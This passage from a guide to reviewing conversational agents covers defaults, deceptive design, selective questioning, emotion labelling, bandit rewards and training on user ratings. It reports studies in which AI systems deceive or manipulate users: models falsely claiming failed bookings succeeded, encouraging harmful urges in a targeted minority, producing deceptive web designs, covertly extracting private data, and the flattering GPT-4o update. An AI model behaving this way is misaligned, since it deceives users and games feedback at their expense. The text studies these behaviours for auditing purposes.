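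When McKenzie and colleagues repeated this task with 259 students, only 38.6% chose the default that suited their goal. In a simpler version, students assigned the employee to one of the jobs, and the employee could switch on request. Of 265 students, 61.5% chose the right default. In an everyday example, students had to text a friend to propose one restaurant for lunch and offer to switch to another. Of 146 students, 87.7% proposed the restaurant they had been told to prefer.

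In another task, 167 students had to enrol others automatically in a statistics course and a methods course, in the order the instructions told them to prefer. Most (77.8%) succeeded, but 37 chose the wrong order. In their explanations, 30 of these 37 expressed the opposite preference to the one in the instructions, and some had evidently substituted their own. So some apparent ignorance of defaults may come from the habit seen in the Cologne experiment, where people replaced someone else's preference with their own.

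These results do not support the claim that people generally misunderstand defaults. However, participants in all the experiments were told that they had a choice to make, whereas nobody noticed that the €50 placeholder involved a choice. This mistake seems easy to make in a long script, but the experiments did not test it.

### Accepting what a tool suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a suggestion with too little scrutiny because a machine produced it. The bank's writer might ask an AI tool to draft a reply to customers who want to stop their savings plan. The tool produces a friendly message that lists everything the customer will lose and offers to pause the plan but not end it. The message reads well, so the writer pastes it into the script.

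Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, studied how people respond to such suggestions when they build websites. They asked 20 people recruited online to use ChatGPT to create pages for a fictitious shoe shop. Participants first requested a product overview or a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Then, in two further rounds, they asked ChatGPT to make customers more likely to buy a particular shoe or sign up. They had to use neutral language, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product."

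All 20 resulting websites contained at least one deceptive design, with a mean of five and a maximum of nine. The designs included countdown timers, limited-time offers and invented customer reviews. ChatGPT gave one disclaimer across all the conversations and never warned anyone about the deceptive designs. Most participants were satisfied with the result and saw no moral problem. When the researchers asked about social implications, only four raised concerns, for example about the fake reviews.

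The study shows that people can end up with deceptive designs they did not ask for, and that many don't object to them. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because Krauß and colleagues did not test whether people would react differently to the same pages from a human designer. Participants were also not allowed to edit the code by hand, though they could ask ChatGPT for changes. Some may have been content simply because the page worked.

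In a larger test without human participants, *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to produce 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. When the prompt didn't say whose interests to favour, 52.5% of the results contained at least one deceptive design. Across all prompts, the share was 100% for banners showing current deals, 82% for membership cancellation forms and 6% for search panels.

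These percentages depend on a broad definition of deception. The most common problem was colour used to encourage action, such as a bright red or green button, which many shoppers would not call deceptive. The reviewers also marked sign-up forms without a privacy policy, although a real shop might put one elsewhere on the page. Other examples are much clearer, such as a cancellation page that offered only to pause the membership. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, so the rates may be different today. Both studies examined web pages, so it is only an inference that tools write chatbot scripts in the same way.

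### Moral views and stereotypes in the script

Designers also have to decide what an agent should refuse or contradict. Wester, Lee and van Berkel (2023), in *Moral Transparency as a Mitigator of Moral Bias in Conversational User Interfaces*, argue that these decisions give an agent its designers' fixed idea of right and wrong, which may conflict with the user's. In March 2023, for instance, they asked ChatGPT why Eindhoven was better than Amsterdam. It replied that, as an AI language model, it could not say that one place was objectively better. This answer attributes the refusal to ChatGPT being a language model, but its designers could have made it compare the cities' rents or parks.

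Wester and colleagues want designers to make such viewpoints visible, for example by explaining a refusal or letting users choose between styles of reply. They imagine a user who calls climate change a sham and wind turbines a waste of money. The chatbot could reply that this is incorrect and that turbines meet 24% of the country's energy demand. Or it could tell the user "That's not true, and you know it" and ask whether they care about the next generation.

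The angrier reply makes the designer's view obvious, but it also uses guilt, one of the emotional appeals a reviewer should look for. It also mixes a question of fact, whether the climate is changing, with the question of how much to spend on turbines, which depends partly on values. A reviewer can ask the team to separate the two, so that the agent corrects factual errors without presenting a moral opinion as a correction. The paper is a conceptual argument and includes no test of whether any of these replies helps users recognise a designer's views.

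Designers can build stereotypes into an agent's voice, name or appearance. Fossa and Sucameli (2022), in *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, describe a strategy they call "bias alignment", in which designers give an agent features that trigger the same social biases as a human doing the same job would. They imagine a company developing an assistant for basic car maintenance. Interviews show that its customers associate mechanics with men, so the company chooses a low-pitched voice to make the assistant seem competent.

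This company is deliberately using its customers' bias. If it had skipped the interviews and chosen the voice because a mechanic "should" sound like that, the stereotype would have been the designers' own. Customers would hear the same voice either way, so the reviewer has to ask how the team chose it. A neutral voice may not avoid the problem, because people can assign a gender to an agent from its task alone. In one study that Fossa and Sucameli cite, a man's hat or a pair of pink earmuffs was enough to make users see a robot as male or female.

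Fossa and Sucameli also consider it a serious possibility that such agents strengthen stereotypes about real people, though they know of no hard evidence for it. For example, customers who get used to hearing a male voice give expert advice might trust female mechanics less. Even without that effect, designers have to decide whether it is acceptable to use a stereotype to make a product more popular. The paper considers positions ranging from allowing gender cues whenever they improve the interaction to using them deliberately to challenge stereotypes.

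A designer can exploit a user's bias by mistake, as the €50 placeholder does with status quo bias. For *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions*, Mildner, Inkoom and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with 15 experts in psychology and dark patterns to discuss how users' biases relate to harmful designs. They used these discussions to build a model that connects design decisions with their consequences and marks moments when designers could reconsider the ethics or add protection for users. The model is useful for deciding when to hold a review, but it rests on the views of a few experts, whom the researchers found through their networks and by word of mouth. It was also not designed to measure how often designers make such mistakes.

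### Who could exploit a designer's bias

A manager can influence a design through the brief. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the language models nine business goals, such as increasing sales, keeping users on the site longer and reducing abandoned shopping carts. None of the goals mentioned deception, but the share of results with a deceptive design rose from 52.5% to 68.3%.

Reducing the share of deceptive designs was harder. A brief with usability goals lowered it to 46.7%, which was not significantly different from having no brief. Some of these goals can even justify a deceptive design. A bright sales banner, for example, has "high visibility". In a second test with two models and six parts of a shop, the best brief listed human values such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent. With that brief, the models produced deceptive designs in 38.9% of cases, compared with 54.2%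 without a brief, but the differences between the briefs were not significant. A manager therefore can't count on a well-worded brief to prevent deceptive designs.

This shows that a brief can change what a design tool produces, but not that managers exploit human designers' biases. Managers may not need to, because a sales target openly changes what the designer is trying to achieve. A designer's bias matters more when the brief relies on an unstated assumption that the designer shares, such as that every customer wants to save.

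A design tool can take advantage of misplaced trust if its suggestions favour someone other than the user. Krauß and colleagues showed that a tool can offer deceptive designs without a warning and that most of their participants accepted them. ChatGPT's training on existing websites is a simpler explanation than deliberate setup, which the study did not show. But companies have sold deceptive features on purpose. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found a plugin for online shops described as a way to "create fake orders of the selected products", and another company promoted a similar service under the title "Fake it till you make it". A shop owner who read these descriptions would have known that the features were deceptive, but a designer who inherited the plugin might never have seen them.

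A sponsor might exploit designers' biases, though this is only a plausible risk. For example, an investment company could sponsor the bank's chatbot and supply a profile of the "typical customer" as a young professional with money to spare. A design team of young professionals would probably think the profile was right. There is some evidence that conflicting interests affect how people set defaults. In an earlier game that McKenzie and colleagues describe, choice architects chose the best default for the other player 98% of the time when both wanted the same outcome, but only 56% when their interests conflicted. However, these architects were responding to incentives, and nobody was exploiting their biases.

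### Keeping an assumption log

A team can check for all these biases by keeping a log. For each line that presents a choice, the team writes down the assumption behind the line and where that assumption came from, such as a designer, a brief, a sponsor or a tool. Before any test, the team predicts what users will do and records which result would make it change the design. People who differ from the team in a relevant way then review the entry. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might look for the bank's chatbot.

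| Assumption | Where it came from | Prediction | Reviewers | What would change the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers who open the chat want to save | The designer's own habits | When asked what they need, at least 60 in 100 mention saving | Customers with an overdraft | Below 60, the chatbot opens with "What can I help you with?" |
| €50 a month suits most savers | A placeholder in the code | When customers enter their own amount, the median is between €40 and €60 | People with irregular incomes | Outside this range, the chatbot stops suggesting an amount |
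| Customers want to hear what they will lose before they stop a plan | An AI tool's draft | At least half say afterwards that the list was useful | People who recently stopped a plan | Below half, the chatbot stops the plan at once |

Some evidence supports writing assumptions down. Chen and colleagues asked the language models to explain each design, including what would make it appear and what users could do with it. They added these questions after labelling the first 30 results, because they often couldn't judge a design from its appearance. The answers revealed, for example, sign-up forms that would open after users had browsed for a while and that they couldn't close. A chatbot team can answer the same questions about each line in its script. But every prompt in the study included the questions, so the study can't show whether explaining a design also improves it. The explanations also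 came from software rather than human designers.

Predictions help to reveal errors. Ambuehl and colleagues could measure false consensus only because they had asked the architects to guess people's choices and could compare the guesses with the actual choices. But discovering an error does not necessarily correct it. When the researchers told a further group of architects how people had chosen, the bias was no weaker. The team therefore has good reason to write down in advance what it will do if its prediction is wrong, instead of relying on the result to change its mind.

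The evidence for outside reviewers is less direct. Since people's guesses about others lean towards their own choices, a mixed group should at least disagree more often and so notice assumptions to discuss. Information from users can also affect decisions. In Cologne, architects imposed less patience on impatient people who were happy that way than on those who often regretted it, but they still projected their own ideals.

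Reviewers also need to agree on what they are looking for. The four people who labelled the shop designs for Chen and colleagues disagreed a lot at first, even though they all had a background in interaction design. After they discussed the difficult cases and refined their written criteria, their agreement averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect. A bank that invites customers to review its chatbot should therefore give them specific questions, such as "What would you have wanted to ask here?"

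Recording what would change the design makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result as a success, just as preregistering an experiment does. None of these studies tested this step with designers, or tried the whole procedure on a conversational agent. A company could run such a test by giving two teams the same brief, asking only one to keep a log, and having reviewers compare the two chatbots without knowing which team kept it.

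## Checking what the system observes about its user

An assumption log has a row for every line that presents a choice, so it doesn't show questions that nobody thought to write. These omissions matter because an agent can act only on what it asks, senses or stores. For example, a hotel chatbot that never asks whether a traveller uses a wheelchair can compare prices and locations accurately and still recommend a hotel with steps at the entrance. A reviewer who checks only the comparison will miss the problem.

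The traveller can't tell from the conversation whether the designer forgot the question or left it out because the answer would favour another hotel.

### One question, two shoppers

The headphone question, "wearing comfort or battery life?", can steer a choice, as a numerical example in Jiapeng Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows. Li scores two products from 0 to 10 on three attributes. Li does not name the attribute on which product A is strong, so we assume here that it is sound quality.

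| Product | Sound quality | Wearing comfort | Battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

Both products fit the shopper's budget of 160. Each simulated shopper has three weights that add up to 1, one for each attribute. Li uses them to calculate how well product *a* suits that shopper:

U(*a*) = Σ *wⱼ* × *vⱼ*(*a*)/10 − (*p*(*a*) − *p*ₘᵢₙ)/400

Here *wⱼ* is the shopper's weight for attribute *j*, *vⱼ*(*a*) is the product's score on that attribute, *p*(*a*) is the product's price and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the price of the cheapest product. The last term makes a more expensive product slightly less attractive. For B, it subtracts 11/400, or 0.0275.

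One shopper is a sound lover, with weights of 0.68 for sound, 0.22 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. The other is a comfort lover, with weights of 0.22, 0.68 and 0.10. Battery life matters least to both, so both truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and the recommender suggests B to both. This suits the comfort lover, who gets 0.801 from B and would have got 0.530 from A. The sound lover gets 0.525 from B (0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.0275) but would have got 0.760 from A.

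The recommender makes a sensible choice with the information it has. If it starts by treating every set of weights as equally likely, the average weights after the answer "wearing comfort" are 1/3 for sound, 1/2 for comfort and 1/6 for battery life. With those weights, B scores 0.71 and A scores 0.60. If the assistant had instead asked the user to choose between sound and comfort, the sound lover would have answered "sound", and the same calculation would have given A 0.72 and B 0.54.

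### Forty cases with simulated shoppers

Li tested the effect on 40 cases involving chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. A language model wrote the assistant's question under one of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off between the products. A mildly commercial one added that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product, but told the model to remain helpful. The targeted instruction was to ask about the sponsored product's greatest strength and leave out its rival's. The recommender received the products, the question and the answer, but no information about the sponsor.

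The language model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions, 40% after mildly commercial ones and 70% after targeted ones. Compared with neutral questions, the targeted ones left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The average loss was 0.055 on the utility scale, with a plausible range of 0.029 to 0.083. A second language model made the same choices when Li gave it the same questions and answers.

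The mild incentive did not change any recommendation. Under that instruction, the model still asked about both attributes that distinguished the products in 39 of 40 cases. The experiment therefore shows the effect deliberate omission can have, but gives no evidence that assistants omit things merely because a platform has something to sell.

The jump from 40% to 70% is also a poor guide to what would happen in a real shop. The shoppers were simulated, and they always knew their own weights and answered honestly. Li invented the weights and the utility scale, and gave every product category the same simple structure, in which each product had one strength and the products were equal on a third attribute.

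A reviewer who checks only whether a recommendation follows from the shopper's answers can miss that the conversation left out the main trade-off. Li had another language model judge 20 randomly chosen targeted conversations. It found all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said, although five left the shopper worse off by more than 0.05. It also found that none of the 20 conversations had covered the main trade-off.

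### Questions that somebody pays for

A seller could pay a platform to bring up a particular subject. Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, worked out how a platform might sell this kind of influence. In their example, a user asks about running shoes. The user may be a beginner or experienced and may run on trails or roads, with all four combinations equally likely. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. The other sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30.

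The trail-shoe ad succeeds with 90% of experienced trail runners and 30% of beginners on trails. The road-shoe ad succeeds with 80% of beginners on roads and 40% of experienced road runners. Neither ad succeeds with anyone else. If the platform learns nothing more about the user, its best choice is the trail-shoe ad, which is worth $15 on average. Before choosing an ad, the platform can display a suggestion for the user to click.

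| Suggestion | If the user clicks | If the user doesn't click | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | Trail ad, worth $30 (half of users) | Road ad, worth $18 (half of users) | $24.00 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | Trail ad, worth $45 (a quarter of users) | Road ad, worth $12 (three quarters of users) | $20.25 |

The platform should therefore ask about trails. Runners benefit too, because they see a more relevant ad. But the calculation includes only the value to advertisers, so a question has value only if its answer can change which ad wins. Asking "Do you need new shoes at all?" might save the runner money, but it would add no value in this calculation if a "no" made both ads worthless.

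Bhawalkar and colleagues, who all have ties to Google, present this as theory and make no claims about their employers' plans. They warn that advertisers should influence a conversation only "with utmost care".

Amazon already sells a related product, paid prompts that appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking one can open a chat with the company's shopping assistant. Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced that the prompts would be generally available to US advertisers from 25 March. Amazon enrols existing ad campaigns automatically. In *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), the company reports that almost one in five shoppers who engage with a prompt go on to discuss the brand further, but it does not report how many would have asked about the brand anyway.

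Unlike Li's targeted questions, which ask shoppers what they need, these prompts suggest questions for shoppers to ask about a product. Advertisers can pay to bring up a subject this way, so a reviewer should record who chose each suggested question. The idea that such software serves both buyers and sellers is older than today's AI shopping assistants. *Double Agents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses the term for recommendation systems that help buyers while steering them for sellers.

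### When users have no answer yet

A balanced question can still fail if the user has no preference to report. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of a hiking boot's tread, can't say how much they want. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation.

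Nobody answered all ten questions directly. People could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature was equally easy or hard for everyone, so a designer can't prepare one list of features that need explaining. The study was small, and being able to state a preference does not show that someone would be happy with the sweater.

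The researchers also tested agents on simulated shoppers who began with only a few formed preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but the shoppers ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation with it. Newer models may do better, but the gap shows how much can depend on what an agent helps its user notice.

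If a form requires an answer, a shopper who doesn't understand "viscose or lyocell?" may pick one at random, and the agent will store it as a preference. Allowing "I don't know" avoids the false record, but the agent then has to choose which examples to show and what to explain, and those choices can also steer the shopper. If every example of a warm sweater comes from the same brand, the shopper may associate warmth with that brand.

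### Emotion labels as design decisions

Some agents also estimate how their users feel. Their designers must first decide which emotions the agent can recognise. For example, Kalashnikova and colleagues recorded people in Paris talking with a robot, a smart speaker or another human. Annotators listened to the participants' speech and labelled it with 17 fine-grained emotions, which the researchers then merged into seven broad classes.

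| Broad class | Fine-grained labels |
|---|---|
| Joy | Amusement, confidence, enthusiasm, interest, satisfaction |
| Fear | Anxiety, doubt, embarrassment |
| Sadness | Reluctance, lack of interest |
| Anger | Aggressiveness, irritation |
| Surprise | Surprise |
| Disgust | Contempt, irony, mockery |
| Neutral | Neutral |

Merging labels gives a learning system more examples of each class but removes distinctions. If a voice assistant were trained on the seven classes and a bored customer said "I suppose so", it might detect Sadness and offer comfort. If a customer doubted a price, the assistant might detect Fear and offer reassurance instead of an explanation.

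The Joy class includes both interest and confidence, so a system trained on the broad classes could not tell them apart. This matters for nudging because participants who changed their answers after a nudge sounded more interested than the others and, early in the conversation, less confident. More than half of all the labelled segments fell into the Joy class, which doesn't mean that participants were mostly happy. Kalashnikova and colleagues think the share was this high partly because they had advertised a study about ecology and machines, which attracted people interested in those subjects.

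The annotators were three students of sociology, literature and philosophy. All were 23 years old and native speakers of French, while more than half of the participants were over 45. Two annotators labelled each conversation and could give a segment two labels when they were unsure. They had access to the videos but, after several tries, decided not to use them because they felt that a participant's appearance might influence them. This may have avoided one bias, but the labels don't reflect a smile or a raised eyebrow unless it changed the participant's voice.

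The researchers annotated only the 73 of 98 participants whose opinions had clearly changed, so a system trained on the corpus would have no examples from the other 25. Its designers would also need to check the list of labels, because the results include "hesitation", which is not among the 17 labels listed and may be another name for doubt.

The annotators' agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

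κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if two annotators would agree on 40% of segments by chance, a kappa of 0.66 means they actually agreed on about 80%.

Kalashnikova and colleagues call this "substantial" and cite a 2012 article on kappa by Mary McHugh. However, *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study that uses two kappa scales, shows that "substantial" is Landis and Koch's word for values from 0.61 to 0.80. On McHugh's stricter scale, 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate". The choice of word matters less than the fact that kappa measures whether two students heard the same thing, not whether the speaker felt it.

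### Acted, heard and felt emotions

In a collection of Italian recordings called Emozionalmente, listeners often heard a different emotion from the one the speaker was acting. The 431 speakers recorded 6,902 clips, acting one of seven emotions in each, and five listeners judged each clip. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that individual judgements matched the acted emotion 66% of the time, while the most common of the five votes matched it 79% of the time. The most common vote was correct for 92% of neutral clips but only 67% of fear clips, and listeners often confused fear with sadness.

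A designer who quotes the 79% is describing the majority vote of five listeners, and a single listener would do worse. The vote can also make an ambiguous clip look clear-cut. When two emotions tied, the researchers chose one by its position in a list, because their software needed a single answer. A model trained to predict the winning emotion was right for 92% of the clips on which all five listeners agreed, but for only 48% of the ties. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a dissertation, argues that majority voting often overlooks real differences in how people perceive emotion. A reviewer can ask whether the designers kept the individual votes.

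Asking people what they felt is a better test than using the actor's instructions or the listeners' votes, which don't show what a person felt. Labat, Demeester and Hoste did this in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025). Their 179 participants chatted with what they believed was an automated customer service agent, but a human typed the replies. Participants then labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and other people labelled the same messages. The two sets of labels differed notably. They matched best for neutral messages, gratitude and anger, perhaps because customers often put thanks and complaints into words.

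Outside readers did no better with written posts. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared their labels with the writers' own and found agreement (kappa) between 0 and 0.45. Language models outperformed the human readers on most emotions, but their agreement with the writers was still low to fair. So an agent may read emotions as well as a stranger does and still often be wrong about its user.

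A low agreement score needs investigation because people can disagree for different reasons. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined the labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two assistants named an emotion in 1,593 and 1,369 passages, but the third did so in only 184. The assistants could choose "no emotion", so leaving a passage blank did not mean that they had found none. A designer who turns blanks into "neutral" would train a system to treat a passage as calm when an annotator may have skipped it.

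### Estimating how willing a user is to talk

An agent can also estimate a user's state of mind from text and adjust what it says next. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that covertly tried to obtain private information, and tested it with 84 people in China. Participants believed the study was about their general experience with chatbots. After each message, a language model estimated how willing the user was to share private information and how precisely they could do so, and the chatbot chose its approach accordingly.

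This adaptive version obtained the targeted kind of information in 73% of conversations, compared with 57% when it chose its approach at random. The best version with a single fixed approach reached 63%, and one without any of these approaches reached 33%. Participants did not detect the manipulation and often found the chatbot friendly and empathetic. The researchers told them the real purpose afterwards and offered to delete their data.

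The estimates also seem fairly good. In a separate check on 200 conversations from public collections, three models agreed closely with a human annotator, scoring from 0.80 to 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Only the annotator could see the user's next reply, so the check partly tests whether the models could predict how the user would respond. It does not test whether the user would have described their own willingness the same way.

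The participants were 24 years old on average, and the researchers counted what people disclosed without checking whether it was true. Still, the results are more worrying than Pilli and Nallur's attempts to predict individual choices, because here an estimate guided the agent during the conversation. An agent can use a score for "willingness" to decide when to press someone for an answer, even though such a score may sound like harmless personalisation.

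### Auditing what the agent knows and leaves out

A reviewer can begin by listing what the agent records, what it infers and what relevant information it never asks for. Most of what it records will be in the transcript and the stored data, but the operator has to supply the inferred scores and labels. To find the missing questions, the reviewer should identify each product's strongest attribute and list any that the agent never asked about. The reviewer should also list facts that would make the purchase unnecessary, because examining the products' strengths won't uncover them.

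The table applies this to a voice assistant that sells the headphones in Li's example. It adds an invented purchase history, emotion label and old pair of headphones.

| Information | Status | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 160 | Recorded | Which products the assistant considers |
| Two earlier purchases from the brand that makes B | Recorded | Whether it mentions B first |
| Comfort matters more than battery life | Recorded | Whether it recommends B |
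| Comfort matters most of all | Inferred, without enough evidence | Whether it considers A |
| "Joy" in the shopper's voice | Inferred | Whether it moves on to payment |
| Importance of sound quality | Never asked | Whether it recommends A |
| Whether the old pair needs only a new cable | Never asked | Whether the shopper buys anything |

The reviewer then tests whether changing one question changes the recommendations. They first write down what several test customers want, including some better suited to A and some better suited to B. Each customer answers the original question, "comfort or battery life?", honestly. The reviewer replaces it with "sound quality or comfort?", keeps the products and customers the same, and runs the test again. A language model may give different replies to the same input, so each version needs several runs.

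If the sound lover gets B after the original question and A after the new one, the question determined the result. If the result stays the same, the reviewer should also try the opposite answer, because the agent may be ignoring the answers. Accidental omissions would probably favour different products in different categories, so if the original questions nearly always favour the most profitable product, the operator should have to explain why.

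If a test customer's preferences are written down in advance, a reviewer can tell whether a recommendation is good for that customer. Li could calculate the sound lover's loss only because the experiment had fixed the weights beforehand. A reviewer reading a real customer's transcript doesn't know the weights. But test customers can't reveal which questions real people would find confusing, so the reviewer should also try both versions with a few real users and let them answer "I don't know".

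An outside reviewer who can't change the agent's questions can volunteer the missing information. After answering "wearing comfort", a test customer could add, "But I care most about sound." If the agent switches to A, it was able to use the information but had never asked for it. Li tried a similar remedy, adding a neutral question whenever the first answer left too much doubt about the best product. The targeted conversations needed the extra question 60% of the time, and adding it reduced the average loss to 0.0008. Asking the neutral question at the start gave the same loss, so fixing the original question is simpler.

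The same comparison works for inferred emotions. The reviewer can say the same words to the assistant in a cheerful voice and a flat one, or ask the operator to turn off the emotion detector for half the runs. For an agent that reads text, the test customer can make the same request after a chatty opening and after a curt one. If the recommendation or the amount of pressure changes, the operator should be able to show which inference caused the change and how often people say it is right about them.

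## Checking what the system rewards

An agent can understand its user correctly and still steer them badly, because its designers also decide what counts as success. Designers can rarely measure what they care about, such as whether a customer ends up better off, so they use a proxy they can measure, such as clicks, sales or ratings. If software learns from that proxy, the proxy becomes its reward signal. A company can steer users openly by instructing a model to favour a sponsor, but a reward signal can have a similar effect without any instruction.

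### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a gym's chatbot offers visitors an annual membership using one of two messages written by a copywriter. Message A is "An annual membership costs €360, and you can't cancel it early. Would you like one?" Message B is "Most people who are serious about getting fit choose the annual membership. Shall I sign you up?" Nobody programs the software to favor either message.

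It can find out with a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler faces the same problem of finding the machine that pays most. A simple version repeats these steps:

1. In nine conversations out of ten, send the message with the higher average score so far. In the tenth, pick a message at random.
2. Record 1 if the visitor signs up and 0 if not.
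3. Update the average for that message, then move on to the next visitor.

The update rule is:

new average = old average + (result − old average) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of times the software has sent that message. If 45 of the first 100 visitors who are sent message B accept it, its average is 0.45. If the next one also accepts, the average rises to 0.45 + 0.55/101, or about 0.455.

After a few hundred conversations, most visitors will see message B. The chatbot now relies on people's tendency to copy others, although nothing in the code refers to it. The random choices keep the software from settling on a message that did well early by chance, but they also mean that the gym never stops experimenting on its visitors.

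A contextual bandit keeps separate estimates of how well each message works in different situations, such as at different times of day. If message B works best after 11 p.m., people who write late will see it more often. The gym would then be targeting tired people without anyone deciding to.

### Counting regret

Now suppose that 30% of visitors accept message A and 20% of those later regret it, while 45% accept message B and 60% of those regret it. These numbers are invented. The table shows the results for 100 visitors per message.

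| Result | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who accept | 30 | 45 |
| Accept and regret it | 6 | 27 |
| Accept and stay satisfied | 24 | 18 |
| Satisfied minus regretful, per visitor | 0.18 | −0.09 |

Software that earns a point for each acceptance selects message B. If the gym instead counts +1 for each satisfied acceptance and −1 for each regretted one, message A scores 0.18 and message B scores −0.09. Making no offer would score 0, a higher score than message B's.

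The gym could also reward every acceptance and subtract a penalty, λ, for each one that a visitor regrets:

Reward for A = 0.30 − 0.06λ

Reward for B = 0.45 − 0.27λ

Message A scores higher when 0.21λ is greater than 0.15, so the penalty λ must exceed about 0.71. A gym that set it at 0.5 could truthfully say it takes regret into account, but its chatbot would still send message B. The +1 and −1 count is the same as a penalty of 2, because each regretted acceptance loses the point it earned and one more.

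A large penalty doesn't help if the gym only guesses how many people have regrets. Suppose the designer would enjoy an annual membership herself, so she assumes that most others would too and that 20% of the people who accept either message will regret it. She would expect message B to produce 36 satisfied members and 9 regretful ones, a score of 0.27, and would choose it over message A. Under her assumption, message A would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 5. A rough survey could correct her, since under the +1 and −1 count message A is better whenever more than 30% of the people who accept message B regret it.

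### Hypernudges

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Yeung (2016) coined that term for nudges that software keeps adjusting with new data. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, the app calculates another from the car's new position and live traffic data.

Such a system uses feedback in three ways. It changes what a person sees in response to their behaviour and surroundings. It sends data to the choice architect, who can store it and use it for other purposes. It adjusts to trends among all its users. In the gym, a visitor's reply could change the next message they receive, stay in the gym's records and affect which messages other visitors see later.

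Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, objects that writers mostly list features of hypernudges without clearly defining them. He proposes that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback, so personalisation alone is not enough. In one study he discusses, American high school students received text messages about applying for financial aid, worded according to how far each student had got with the form. Mills does not count this as a hypernudge, because the messages changed only at set intervals and only with the student's own progress. If he is right, a reviewer can't identify a hypernudge from one message and needs a record of how the messages changed.

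Yeung calls hypernudges "extremely powerful", but her paper makes a legal and political argument and does not measure their effect. Her example of a route-planning app also shows that constant adjustment can serve the user. Drivers usually want to arrive quickly, so scoring routes by travel time is a good proxy for what they want. The gym's visitors, by contrast, do not share its goal of selling as many annual memberships as possible.

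Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, apply the idea to chatbots and voice assistants. They describe software that tries many nudges at different times of day and keeps those that work on a particular person. They argue that because the agent adapts by itself, the user cannot withdraw consent, even if the nudge is meant to help. They imagine an electronic wallet that recommends investments and ask whether someone who once agreed to nudging, perhaps by default, could later stop it and would know how.

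They also state that a smartphone can determine "with a high degree of accuracy" which nudge will work on its owner. Their position paper does not test this, and Pilli and Nallur's later attempts to predict individual choices had little success. But a small difference in scores is enough for a bandit algorithm to favor one message over another, even without information about why the message works or whom it will persuade.

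### Training language models on ratings

A language model composes new sentences, so its designers can't list every message in advance and compare them. Many companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model.

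Paid raters often judge the answers, but companies can also use feedback from ordinary users. In an early study of the risks of such feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

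In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Some of them approved when the chatbot encouraged these urges. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A reviewer who looked only at average behaviour would probably have missed this.

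Two remedies had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then discouraged people from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users, often showed no deterioration.

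These experiments show what a model can learn from ratings, but not how often this happens in real products. Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would get approval. They argue that the risk remains as long as a small share of real people would rate such replies highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' ratings influenced OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

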